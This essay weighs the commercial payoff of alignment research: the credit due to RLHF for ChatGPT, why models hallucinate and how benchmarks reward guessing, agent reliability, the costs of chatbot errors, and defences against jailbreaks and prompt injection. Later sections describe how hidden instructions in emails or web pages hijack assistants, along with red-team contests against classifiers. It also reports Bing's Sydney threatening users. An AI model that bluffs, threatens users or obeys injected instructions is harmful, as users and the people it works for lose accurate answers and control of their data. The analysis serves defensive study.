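Habryka thought that Microsoft had since run the missing experiment. In February 2023 it added a chatbot known as Sydney to its search engine, Bing, and Sydney insulted and threatened some of its users. Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, a chatbot needed RLHF, not just imitation training, to be sold as a product. But one participant in the thread thought Microsoft had simply done the imitation training badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 did not. The comparison with ChatGPT also ignores that Sydney could search the web and that some users planted pages for it to find. Habryka conceded that poor data was a plausible explanation and offered to bet that more imitation training alone would not fix the problem.

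Training on human examples and ratings made a large difference overall, but on balance the evidence suggests that its reinforcement learning step improved ordinary answers only modestly. That step may have done more to prevent embarrassing answers. Christiano's claim about imitation learning is therefore fairly well supported for typical use, but much less so for a public launch by a famous company.

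### Would somebody else have done it?

Even if RLHF had been essential, alignment researchers would deserve full credit only if nobody else would have used it. Habryka argued that others wouldn't have, because no other laboratory focused on capabilities except Anthropic had set up RLHF between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the gap between the releases at about a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which if anything strengthens his argument.

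Habryka's claim about other laboratories was too strong. DeepMind had announced a chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022, and *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023), a report from MIT, lists it beside ChatGPT and Claude as a prominent application of RLHF. But DeepMind's work wasn't independent of OpenAI's. DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper on learning from preferences, and Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's work on fine-tuning language models with human feedback, had moved to DeepMind. Sparrow is therefore not the example Habryka wanted, which was RLHF at a company with no such connections.

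Christiano's strongest example was Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because GPT-3 was so good. Christiano thought Schulman would "pretty obviously" have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that safety also motivated Schulman, who might have stayed away if somebody had persuaded him that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted it because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

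A different reply to Christiano is that imitation was an easy idea to come up with. Several groups were teaching models to follow instructions without reinforcement learning at about the same time as OpenAI, and another participant in these debates called the idea very obvious to anyone hoping to sell a language model. A usable chatbot would therefore probably have been built without RLHF, and RLHF was less valuable because the alternative to it was decent.

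Alignment researchers may also have helped produce the stronger model underlying ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, who led much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 before co-founding Anthropic, later said that his team had scaled the models up because the smaller ones "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". A colleague added that the scaling was part of the work of the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI. But making a model larger isn't alignment research on any useful definition, whatever the motive, and a government that funded alignment research wouldn't expect to be paying for it.

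### An example of counterfactual credit

The fair measure of what a team contributed is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a company sells a chatbot trained with RLHF and earns $20 million a month from it after running costs, or $480 million over two years. Without its alignment team, the company would have adopted RLHF six months later. In the meantime it would have sold a version trained by imitation, which would have earned $14 million a month. The team's contribution is

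6 × ($20 million − $14 million) = $36 million

or 7.5% of the $480 million. If the company would have had nothing to sell during those six months, the contribution rises to $120 million, a quarter of the total.

The benefit of a head start can last longer than the delay. If some customers who came in the first six months stayed out of habit, and were worth an extra $1 million a month for the remaining eighteen months, that adds $18 million to the $36 million. That $18 million adds less to the country's income if those customers would otherwise have bought from a domestic rival, because the company's gain is then partly the rival's loss.

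The length of the delay matters most, and nobody knows it. If RLHF would have been equally likely to arrive after six months or not within the two years, the expected contribution in the simpler case is the average of $36 million and $144 million (24 × $6 million), or $90 million. Christiano and Habryka largely agreed about what RLHF was, but disagreed about the length of the delay and how good the substitute would have been. Together, those two numbers can change the answer severalfold.

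Credit measured by what would have happened without each contributor doesn't have to add up to the total. One commenter gave the example of a company with two founders, neither of whom would have started it alone. Each can claim credit for the company's full value, so their separate contributions add up to twice that value. OpenAI's interface designers, engineers and alignment team could all make similar claims about ChatGPT, and each may be right, even though it would make no sense to add the claims together.

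### Where the $10 billion came from

Christiano first thought Habryka's figure absurd. He doubted that ChatGPT's reception had raised OpenAI's valuation by $10 billion, since the company also had its coding model Codex, its image generator DALL·E and the forthcoming GPT-4. But Habryka meant investment across the whole industry, including spending inside Google and Microsoft. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion and guessed that it could vary by about 50%, or $100–250 billion, from year to year. He attributed half of that variation, $50–125 billion, to which products succeeded. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8–20% of that half. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so RLHF would account for about $5 billion or more.

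Once he understood the definition, Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of 2–5%, and he also helped with the statistics. Variances add, so a hundred independent influences of $10 billion each would together produce a typical swing of only $100 billion (the square root of 100 × 10²). This answers his earlier objection that the total would be impossible if every cause got this much credit.

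All of these inputs were guesses, and another commenter thought the total was inflated. If four big companies each spent $50 billion on AI, at $300,000 in salary and $600,000 in equipment per person, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a workforce of roughly 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter suggested a total of about $50 billion for the major companies. The same percentages would then attribute only $12.5 billion to products, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be most of that.

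The number is easy to confuse with Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI, which MIT Technology Review reported in the same period. That deal was an actual investment, but not all of it can be credited to ChatGPT, let alone to RLHF. Christiano also thought much of this investment would have come anyway when people tried GPT-4, so he would have measured ChatGPT's effect by how many dollars it brought forward and by how long.

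### What laboratories pay for human judgement

AI developers' spending on human feedback, the main ingredient of RLHF, is another indication of the technique's commercial value. Companies such as Surge AI and Scale AI recruit people to write and compare model replies, and sell the results to AI laboratories. By early 2023, the budget for the human labelling behind ChatGPT was rumoured to be in the millions of dollars. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million for Scale AI. Both companies are private, so these figures come from press reports, not published accounts.

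Spending on this scale is good evidence that the work is useful, because a laboratory that pays $100 million for data presumably expects to gain more than that from it. But the spending is too broad a measure of the return on alignment research. Scale AI began by labelling images for self-driving cars and has military customers. Much of what laboratories now buy is worked solutions and tests written by programmers, doctors or mathematicians, which are used in imitation training or reinforcement learning with automatic checks. That work would exist even if nobody had ever trained a reward model on preferences.

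These firms' revenue is also too narrow a measure of the value of learning from preferences. It leaves out the work of the laboratories' own staff, users' unpaid ratings, and feedback generated by other models, which has been replacing some paid comparisons. If AI feedback became good enough to replace all paid comparisons, the firms' revenue would fall while that value stayed the same or rose.

Laboratories may be paying Surge AI for data partly to keep up with one another, in which case the extra data brings them no extra profit. Surge AI's revenue is largely a spillover from research that OpenAI, DeepMind and others paid for and published, and none of it goes to the researchers who worked out the method.

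### When the payoff counts as a harm

Habryka meant his $10 billion figure as a measure of harm. He believed that faster investment would bring dangerous AI sooner, and he worried even more that Microsoft and Google, which he considered less careful than the leading AI laboratories, had joined the race and would make regulation harder. Christiano guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted was aimed more directly at general AI than most. Christiano estimated that his own work on RLHF and early language model training had together shifted the timetable by a few days.

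The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen made a broader version of the complaint in *ASI existential risk* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. He thinks RLHF was crucial to ChatGPT's launch because it made the chatbot polite enough for users, the press and governments to accept, and that the launch then helped start a race to build superintelligence. He mainly fears the destructive power that such systems would give to whoever uses them. He thinks good control over one company's system does little to reduce that danger, because armies, criminals and rival companies can build or adapt others. He calls alignment work "a form of market-supplied safety" because companies will pay for it to help them sell, while work that the market doesn't reward, such as keeping dangerous technologies from spreading, gets too little funding. Jessica Dai took a similar view of the research in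 The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, writing that the field was solving the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for".

Christiano answered that holding back RLHF would have left people unaware of what the models could do, so investment would have come later and more abruptly. He expected most of the valuable safety work to happen when researchers could study systems close to being dangerous, so he thought it was worth starting on the basic method earlier. He also thought it generally unwise to delay AI by refusing to make it do what people want, and compared this to opposing improvements in the tax code so that taxes would hurt more. But he wrote that research on RLHF needed its own argument that it addressed an important failure. He also conceded that some of the follow-up work he had hoped for needed models about a hundred times larger than he expected,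 so researchers could have waited.

The disagreement affects how a government should interpret the sales figures. If Nielsen is right, a large commercial return on alignment research counts partly against it, and the more of ChatGPT's success one attributes to RLHF, the worse the research looks. If Christiano is right, the harm is small, but so is the credit, because most of what happened would have happened soon anyway.

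## What are accuracy and reliability worth to customers?

Many people enjoyed ChatGPT even though it often made things up. A business that uses a chatbot to answer customers has to find its errors or pay for them, so improving accuracy is one of the more plausible ways for alignment research to earn money from companies. Anthropic's early definition of an aligned assistant included honesty, and an honest assistant admits when it doesn't know something. But a model also becomes more accurate when it has learned more facts or can look them up, and alignment research contributes little to those gains.

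### Why models make things up

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem mathematically. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Models rarely get facts wrong when the facts follow a pattern, as spelling does. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a base model that has never seen a person's birthday can't work it out from other people's. But it has learned that sentences about birthdays contain dates, so it gives a date anyway. Models also tend to fail on facts they have seen only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

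Their proof compares how often a model writes errors with how often it would misjudge statements from a list that is half valid and half errors. The model writes errors at least roughly twice as often as it misjudges statements, so one that misjudges 10% of the list would write errors about 20% of the time or more. This holds even if the training text contains no mistakes, but it assumes that there are far more possible errors than valid statements and that the model's probabilities broadly match the text it learned from.

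*PhantomBench* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier experiments, where models were more likely to make things up about concepts that were rarer in their training text. This is a particular problem in law and medicine, where many terms are rare and users often know too little to notice the error.

Developers could train the model afterwards to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do so, because most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

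Consider a question on which a model has a 30% chance of being right. If it guesses, its expected score is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

and if it declines, it gets 0, so guessing is better. Now suppose a wrong answer costs one point. The expected score from guessing becomes

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4

and declining is better. Kalai and colleagues proposed setting the penalty at t/(1 − t) points, where t is how sure the model should be before it answers. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and for t = 0.9 it is 9 points, which would give the same guess an expected score of −6. With this formula, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is greater than t.

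The effect on a whole test can be large. Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. If one always guesses and the other declines to answer when it doesn't know, the guesser gets about 720 right and the other gets 600, so the guesser scores higher despite its roughly 280 wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guesser's score falls to about 440 and the other model's stays at 600.

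Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking guide may still rank that response below a fair answer containing made-up facts. The team wants the main tests to state a penalty for wrong answers in their instructions, because one more specialised hallucination test would have little effect while so many tests reward guessing.

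This account is convenient for OpenAI because it places much of the responsibility on the people who write tests. A developer chooses its own training rewards and could penalise wrong answers even if public benchmarks don't, but it would then fall in the rankings that many buyers look at.

Human feedback can also make language models sound too sure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that labellers often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and a reward model trained on their choices can pass on that preference. The effect depends on what researchers ask labellers to reward. OpenAI's instructions to its labellers, for example, probably made InstructGPT hedge too much.

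### Measuring hallucination

A model that declined every question would never hallucinate, so a useful test has to measure what a model knows as well as how often it invents. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, does this with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, which has about 6,000 questions in six fields. It reports three numbers:

- Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly.
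- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and refusals to answer together. It measures how often a model that doesn't get a question right bluffs instead of admitting ignorance.
- The index adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores refusals. It runs from −100 to 100.

The hallucination rate can be misleading on its own. In autumn 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 1%. A model that knows very little can achieve this by declining nearly every question it can't answer.

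Scores on the index have risen quickly. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 33 by spring 2026, and by autumn it listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. The launch scores may not be strictly comparable with the later ones.

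Together, the index and the accuracy figures roughly show how each model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly and had an index of 20, so it must have answered about 37% wrongly and declined about 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was not among the top three, so it was 56% or less.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
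| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 57% | about 37% | about 6% | 20 | about 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (spring 2026) | at most 56% | at most 23% | at least 21% | 33 | at most 52% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (autumn 2026) | 67% | about 24% | about 9% | 43 | about 73% |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model of the spring, but it scored well below Gemini 3.1 Pro because it gave wrong answers far more often when it should have declined to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by answering more questions correctly while giving about as many wrong answers. When it didn't have the right answer, it still gave a wrong one roughly three times in four.

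### Are more capable models more reliable?

A customer who gives a task to an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, also cares whether it will do the same task correctly tomorrow. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows its approach from aviation and nuclear engineering and splits reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (limited damage when something goes wrong).

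Their measure of consistent outcomes averages

(2p − 1)²

over all the tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. Suppose one agent always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth. It scores 1, because every task has a p of either 1 or 0. An agent that has a 90% chance on every task scores 0.64. Both succeed 90% of the time, but the customer can learn to keep the tenth kind of task away from the first agent, while any of the second agent's work might be wrong.

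The team tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a general test that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They left out the other 24 τ-bench tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each model attempted each task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed the format of data, and made the agents' tools fail at random 20% of the time.

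Reliability improved only slightly over the two years, even though the models became much more accurate. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Most handled tool failures well, but many did worse when a request was rephrased.

Recent models did improve in other ways. They were noticeably better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched how often they succeeded. They also broke fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But a model can be well calibrated on average and still be unable to identify which of its attempts failed. That ability improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it.

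Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more between runs. This may not last, because a model that becomes capable enough will also become consistent. An agent with a 99% chance of succeeding at every task would score 0.96 for consistency. The researchers discuss this objection, and they acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of real work and that running the models in different software might change the results. The newest models they tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but not GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Their evidence shows that a more accurate model isn't automatically more reliable, but it can't settle how reliable the best current agents are.

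### What errors have cost

The best-known legal case over a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death, that a passenger could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the airline's website ruled out claims made after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. It argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the C$1,630.36 paid for the flights and the C$979.48 they should have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

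The chatbot in Moffatt v. Air Canada may not have been a language model, though people often cite the case as an example of AI hallucination. Moffatt used it on 11 November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. The case matters because the tribunal refused to treat a chatbot as a separate party that could take the blame.

A mistake by Deloitte's Australian firm cost much more. The firm wrote a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations under a contract worth about A$440,000. Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune that it contained alleged AI-generated errors, including references to academic papers that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, or about 22% of the contract. The refund doesn't include the cost of correcting the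 report or any business that Deloitte lost.

Neither sum is large for a company of that size, and famous cases are a poor guide to how often errors happen. CX Today's *McKinsey's State Of AI* reports that in a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 51% of respondents had experienced at least one negative consequence from AI, and 30% had experienced inaccuracy. In a separate McKinsey survey around the start of 2026, only about 8% of organisations reported an AI-related incident. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, and most inaccuracies are probably not serious enough for a company to record as incidents.

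### How checking uses up the saving

The larger cost for most customers is probably the time that employees spend looking for errors. Suppose a task takes 40 minutes by hand. With an agent, a worker needs only 10 minutes to give instructions, which saves 30 minutes. But the worker then spends 10 minutes checking the result, and one time in ten the agent has failed and the worker has to do the whole task by hand. The average time is

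10 + 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 24 minutes

so the real saving is 16 minutes, about half of what it first appeared to be. If checking took 26 minutes, as it might for a document full of citations, the saving would be zero.

This assumes that the worker catches every failure. If one failure in five gets past the check, the average time falls slightly, to 23.2 minutes, but two tasks in every hundred now go out with an error. The saving of 16.8 minutes disappears if each of those errors takes 14 hours to put right (840 minutes × 2% = 16.8). A wrong tax return could easily take that long to fix, but a clumsy internal email probably wouldn't, so it might make sense to skip the check for the email.

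Better reliability can help in two ways. Halving the failure rate to one in twenty would save this worker only 2 more minutes per task. Now suppose instead that the agent still fails one time in ten but marks a fifth of its results as doubtful, and that all the failures are among them. The worker can check only those, and the average time becomes

10 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 16 minutes

which saves another 8 minutes. In this example, it is worth four times as much for the agent to know when it has failed as it is to halve the number of failures. Real agents are far from this ideal, and recognising their own failures is one of the skills that hadn't improved on GAIA.

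### Does unreliability hold back adoption?

Rabanser and colleagues cite a study in which Anthropic asked more than 80,000 people around the world about AI. The most common concern was unreliability, including the work of verifying answers.

Survey evidence from companies is less clear. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), which covers about 500 organisations, 74% of respondents called inaccuracy a highly relevant risk, and nearly two-thirds named security and risk concerns as the top barrier to using agents on a large scale. But the respondents were responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment, so they were likely to put risk first, and McKinsey sells advice on managing these risks. Security concerns also include attacks by outsiders, which a more accurate model wouldn't prevent.

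McKinsey's broader survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), questioned 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June. About 20% said that operating costs, such as the price of running the models, had limited their organisation's use of AI. The report lists inaccuracy among the risks that companies are working to reduce, but gives no figure for how many have limited their use because of it.

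Companies are also adopting agents despite the weak gains in reliability. Among organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, the share using agents at scale rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Agents that write software are among the most widely used, which fits Rabanser and colleagues' explanation that these agents don't have to be very reliable because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect. When an agent answers customers unattended, nobody catches its mistakes, so a 90% success rate that is good enough for an assistant may be unacceptable.

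Unreliability may therefore affect how companies use AI more than whether they use it. It may also reduce what they gain. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 80% of respondents said that AI had made them more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same as the year before. Time spent checking AI's output could explain part of the gap. McKinsey puts more weight on companies' failure to redesign their work around AI, and the survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

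It is harder to say what buyers would pay for accuracy. AlphaSense's *The 2026 State of AI for Business and Finance* (2026) found that accuracy was the feature buyers most wanted, ahead of privacy, output quality and speed. But AlphaSense sells AI research tools to businesses, so it has an interest in this result, and respondents did not have to pay for the features they said they wanted. A controlled study would offer buyers products that differed only in error rate and price, set both at random, and record what the buyers chose. This would separate the value of accuracy from that of the seller's brand and the model's other abilities.

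The checking example suggests that, if the worker's time costs $60 an hour, an agent that reliably flagged its own failures would be worth up to $8 more per task than one that didn't. The seller might collect much less if rivals offered the same feature.

### How much of the improvement came from alignment research?

Much of the recent gain in models' factual accuracy seems to come from greater knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 10 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the AA-Omniscience index without giving fewer wrong answers. If it had also declined to answer as often as Gemini when it lacked the answer, it would have scored about 50 instead of 43. So greater knowledge added about 10 points on this test, and better honesty would have added about 7 more. Comparing models from two companies is crude, and alignment researchers may have contributed to some of the gain in other ways.

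Other improvements come from reasoning, in which models write out intermediate steps. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word and counted one. Search tools also help because a model can look up facts it never learned. But Kalai and colleagues note that when a search finds nothing useful, a test with no penalty for wrong answers still rewards guessing.

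Alignment research probably deserves credit for some of the rest. Several studies found that training models on the preferences of people or other models reduced errors such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 when working from a supplied text. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' calibration and rule-following improved while their consistency didn't, which suggests to them that developers deliberately trained for the first two. They inferred this from test results, since they couldn't see how the companies trained their models. They also warn that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share, so a commercial return on reliability isn't evidence of progress against that danger.

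The most valuable improvement in the checking example, an agent's ability to recognise its own failures, is close to what alignment researchers mean by honesty. The change to the tests that Kalai and colleagues propose would encourage this ability and cost little. But a developer that trains its model to admit ignorance before the tests change will fall in the rankings, and after the tests change its competitors will benefit as much as it does.

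## Does resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection sell?

A company that buys an AI model has to worry about attackers as well as the model's own mistakes. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it do something its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against the person it is working for. Sellers often group both defences under security, though they protect different people.

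### Who gains from each defence

When a user jailbreaks a chatbot to get help making a poison, he gets what he wanted, and the possible victims are strangers who have no contract with the seller. The seller may face bad publicity, a lawsuit or new regulation. Jailbreak resistance therefore protects the public and the seller's reputation. Most paying customers gain nothing from it directly, and some are slightly worse off when the safeguards block a harmless request.

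Businesses with public chatbots are a partial exception. If a visitor gets a bank's chatbot to write something obscene, the screenshots show the bank's logo. The Air Canada case suggests that a business can't count on shifting the blame.

The victim of prompt injection is usually the customer. An email assistant that obeys a stranger's hidden instructions might send them the customer's files or passwords, so customers have the same reason to pay for protection as for a good lock. Outsiders can also suffer, for example if the hijacked assistant sends fraudulent emails to everyone in the customer's address book.

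On this reasoning, prompt-injection resistance should sell better than jailbreak resistance. But jailbreak resistance has another commercial use, since it may allow developers to release a powerful model at all. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wrote that they wanted safeguards to "enable the wide deployment of LLMs with advanced scientific capabilities". They did the work as part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of more capable models. If a company won't sell a model without a safeguard, the safeguard is worth the difference between what that model earns and what a weaker one would have earned. This value depends on the company or a regulator upholding the rule.

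### How the defences work

Developers start with safety training, which uses methods such as RLHF to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. It adds no computation to each request, but it can make a model refuse harmless requests too. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. Safety training alone also works poorly against people trying to get around it. Sharma and colleagues found that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked only 14% of jailbreaks that worked on a model without safety training.

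Many developers add classifiers, which are separate models that estimate whether a text is harmful. An input classifier checks the user's request, and an output classifier checks the reply as the main model writes it and can cut it off. The seller pays for the extra computing on every request, including the great majority that are harmless, and some customers have harmless requests refused.

Prompt injection is harder to filter because the same instruction can be fine coming from the user and an attack coming from a stranger's web page. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes how several companies layer their defenses. Microsoft, for instance, strengthens the standing instructions it gives a model, separates untrusted material from trusted material and runs detection tools. Customers can also protect themselves by limiting what an agent may do. An agent that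 can't make payments can't be tricked into making one, though it is less useful.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of what jailbreak resistance costs. Its researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote thousands of examples of allowed and forbidden content, and the team trained classifiers on them. When a new threat appears, the team can change the list and generate new examples.

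Sharma and colleagues ran two main tests, on different systems. In one, people attacked a prototype. The team recruited them through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to find security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. The team offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all dangerous questions in a subject. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's answer.

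Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to jailbreak the prototype, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions. Even with each participant's reports combined, nobody answered more than six questions in as much detail as an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, so nobody could have sold it.

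The other test used a cheaper and less cautious version that covered only chemical weapons. Automated attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model with safety training alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, though the rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. These are the better-known figures, but the system that people spent thousands of hours attacking was the other one, which was unusable. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also reports that a bug bounty on the first generation turned up one universal jailbreak.

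A 23.7% increase in the cost of running models is large for a seller. A company that spends 40 cents of every dollar of revenue on running its models would spend another 9.5 cents on the classifiers.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, cut this cost sharply. Their system begins with a probe, a small calculation on the numbers that Claude produces anyway while writing a reply. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, which judges the reply together with the request. Since the probe only passes suspicious exchanges on and doesn't refuse them, the team could afford to make it oversensitive. The paper compares four designs:

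| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious flaws found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a strong one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a strong classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final design adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. In the example above, that would cost less than half a cent per dollar of revenue.

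People attacked the final design for an estimated 1,736 hours, making about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious flaw, meaning an attack that got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. No attack worked on all eight. This is a good result, but the count is very small. At the first design's rate, the same number of attempts would have found between three and four flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final design could easily have looked safer than the two in the middle of the table by luck, but it has a clear advantage over them in its lower cost.

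The fall in refusals is also smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic reports (from 0.38% to 0.05%). When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their comparison, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so the new system cut refusals by about a third.

The system has not ended jailbreaks either. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Attackers who succeed seem to get a worse model, though. When the team tried two kinds of jailbreak on Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. The researchers expected attackers to find methods that do less damage.

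Jailbreak resistance has thus become much cheaper for Anthropic, which weakens the idea that a developer needs customers to pay for it. It is less clear whether this work counts as alignment research. Leike, by then at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers, and the classifiers help a system behave as its developer intends, but they are filters and leave the model's own tendencies unchanged.

Other developers' results are harder to judge. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long tasks. It credits new training techniques. According to VentureBeat, the testing company Promptfoo found in independent tests that jailbreaks of an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% of the time when the attacker could continue over several turns.

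### Prompt-injection results in 2026

Developers publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, which includes a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The figures give the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
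|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the model as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. The article also notes that OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Zero successes in 129 is impressive, but it is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%, and real attackers may think of something the test didn't include.

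Anthropic published this comparison and came first in it, so some caution is sensible, but another test gave a similar result. In May 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard on the benchmark-collecting site Wizwand, showed attacks succeeding 10.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% against GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better than the GPT and Gemini models, at 16.6%.

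Governments have also tested models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a contest run by Gray Swan. CAISI, which tests AI models, analysed the results with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. The number of successes varied sharply between models, and more capable models weren't always safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was less common. Customers of a weak model are therefore exposed to attacks developed against other models.

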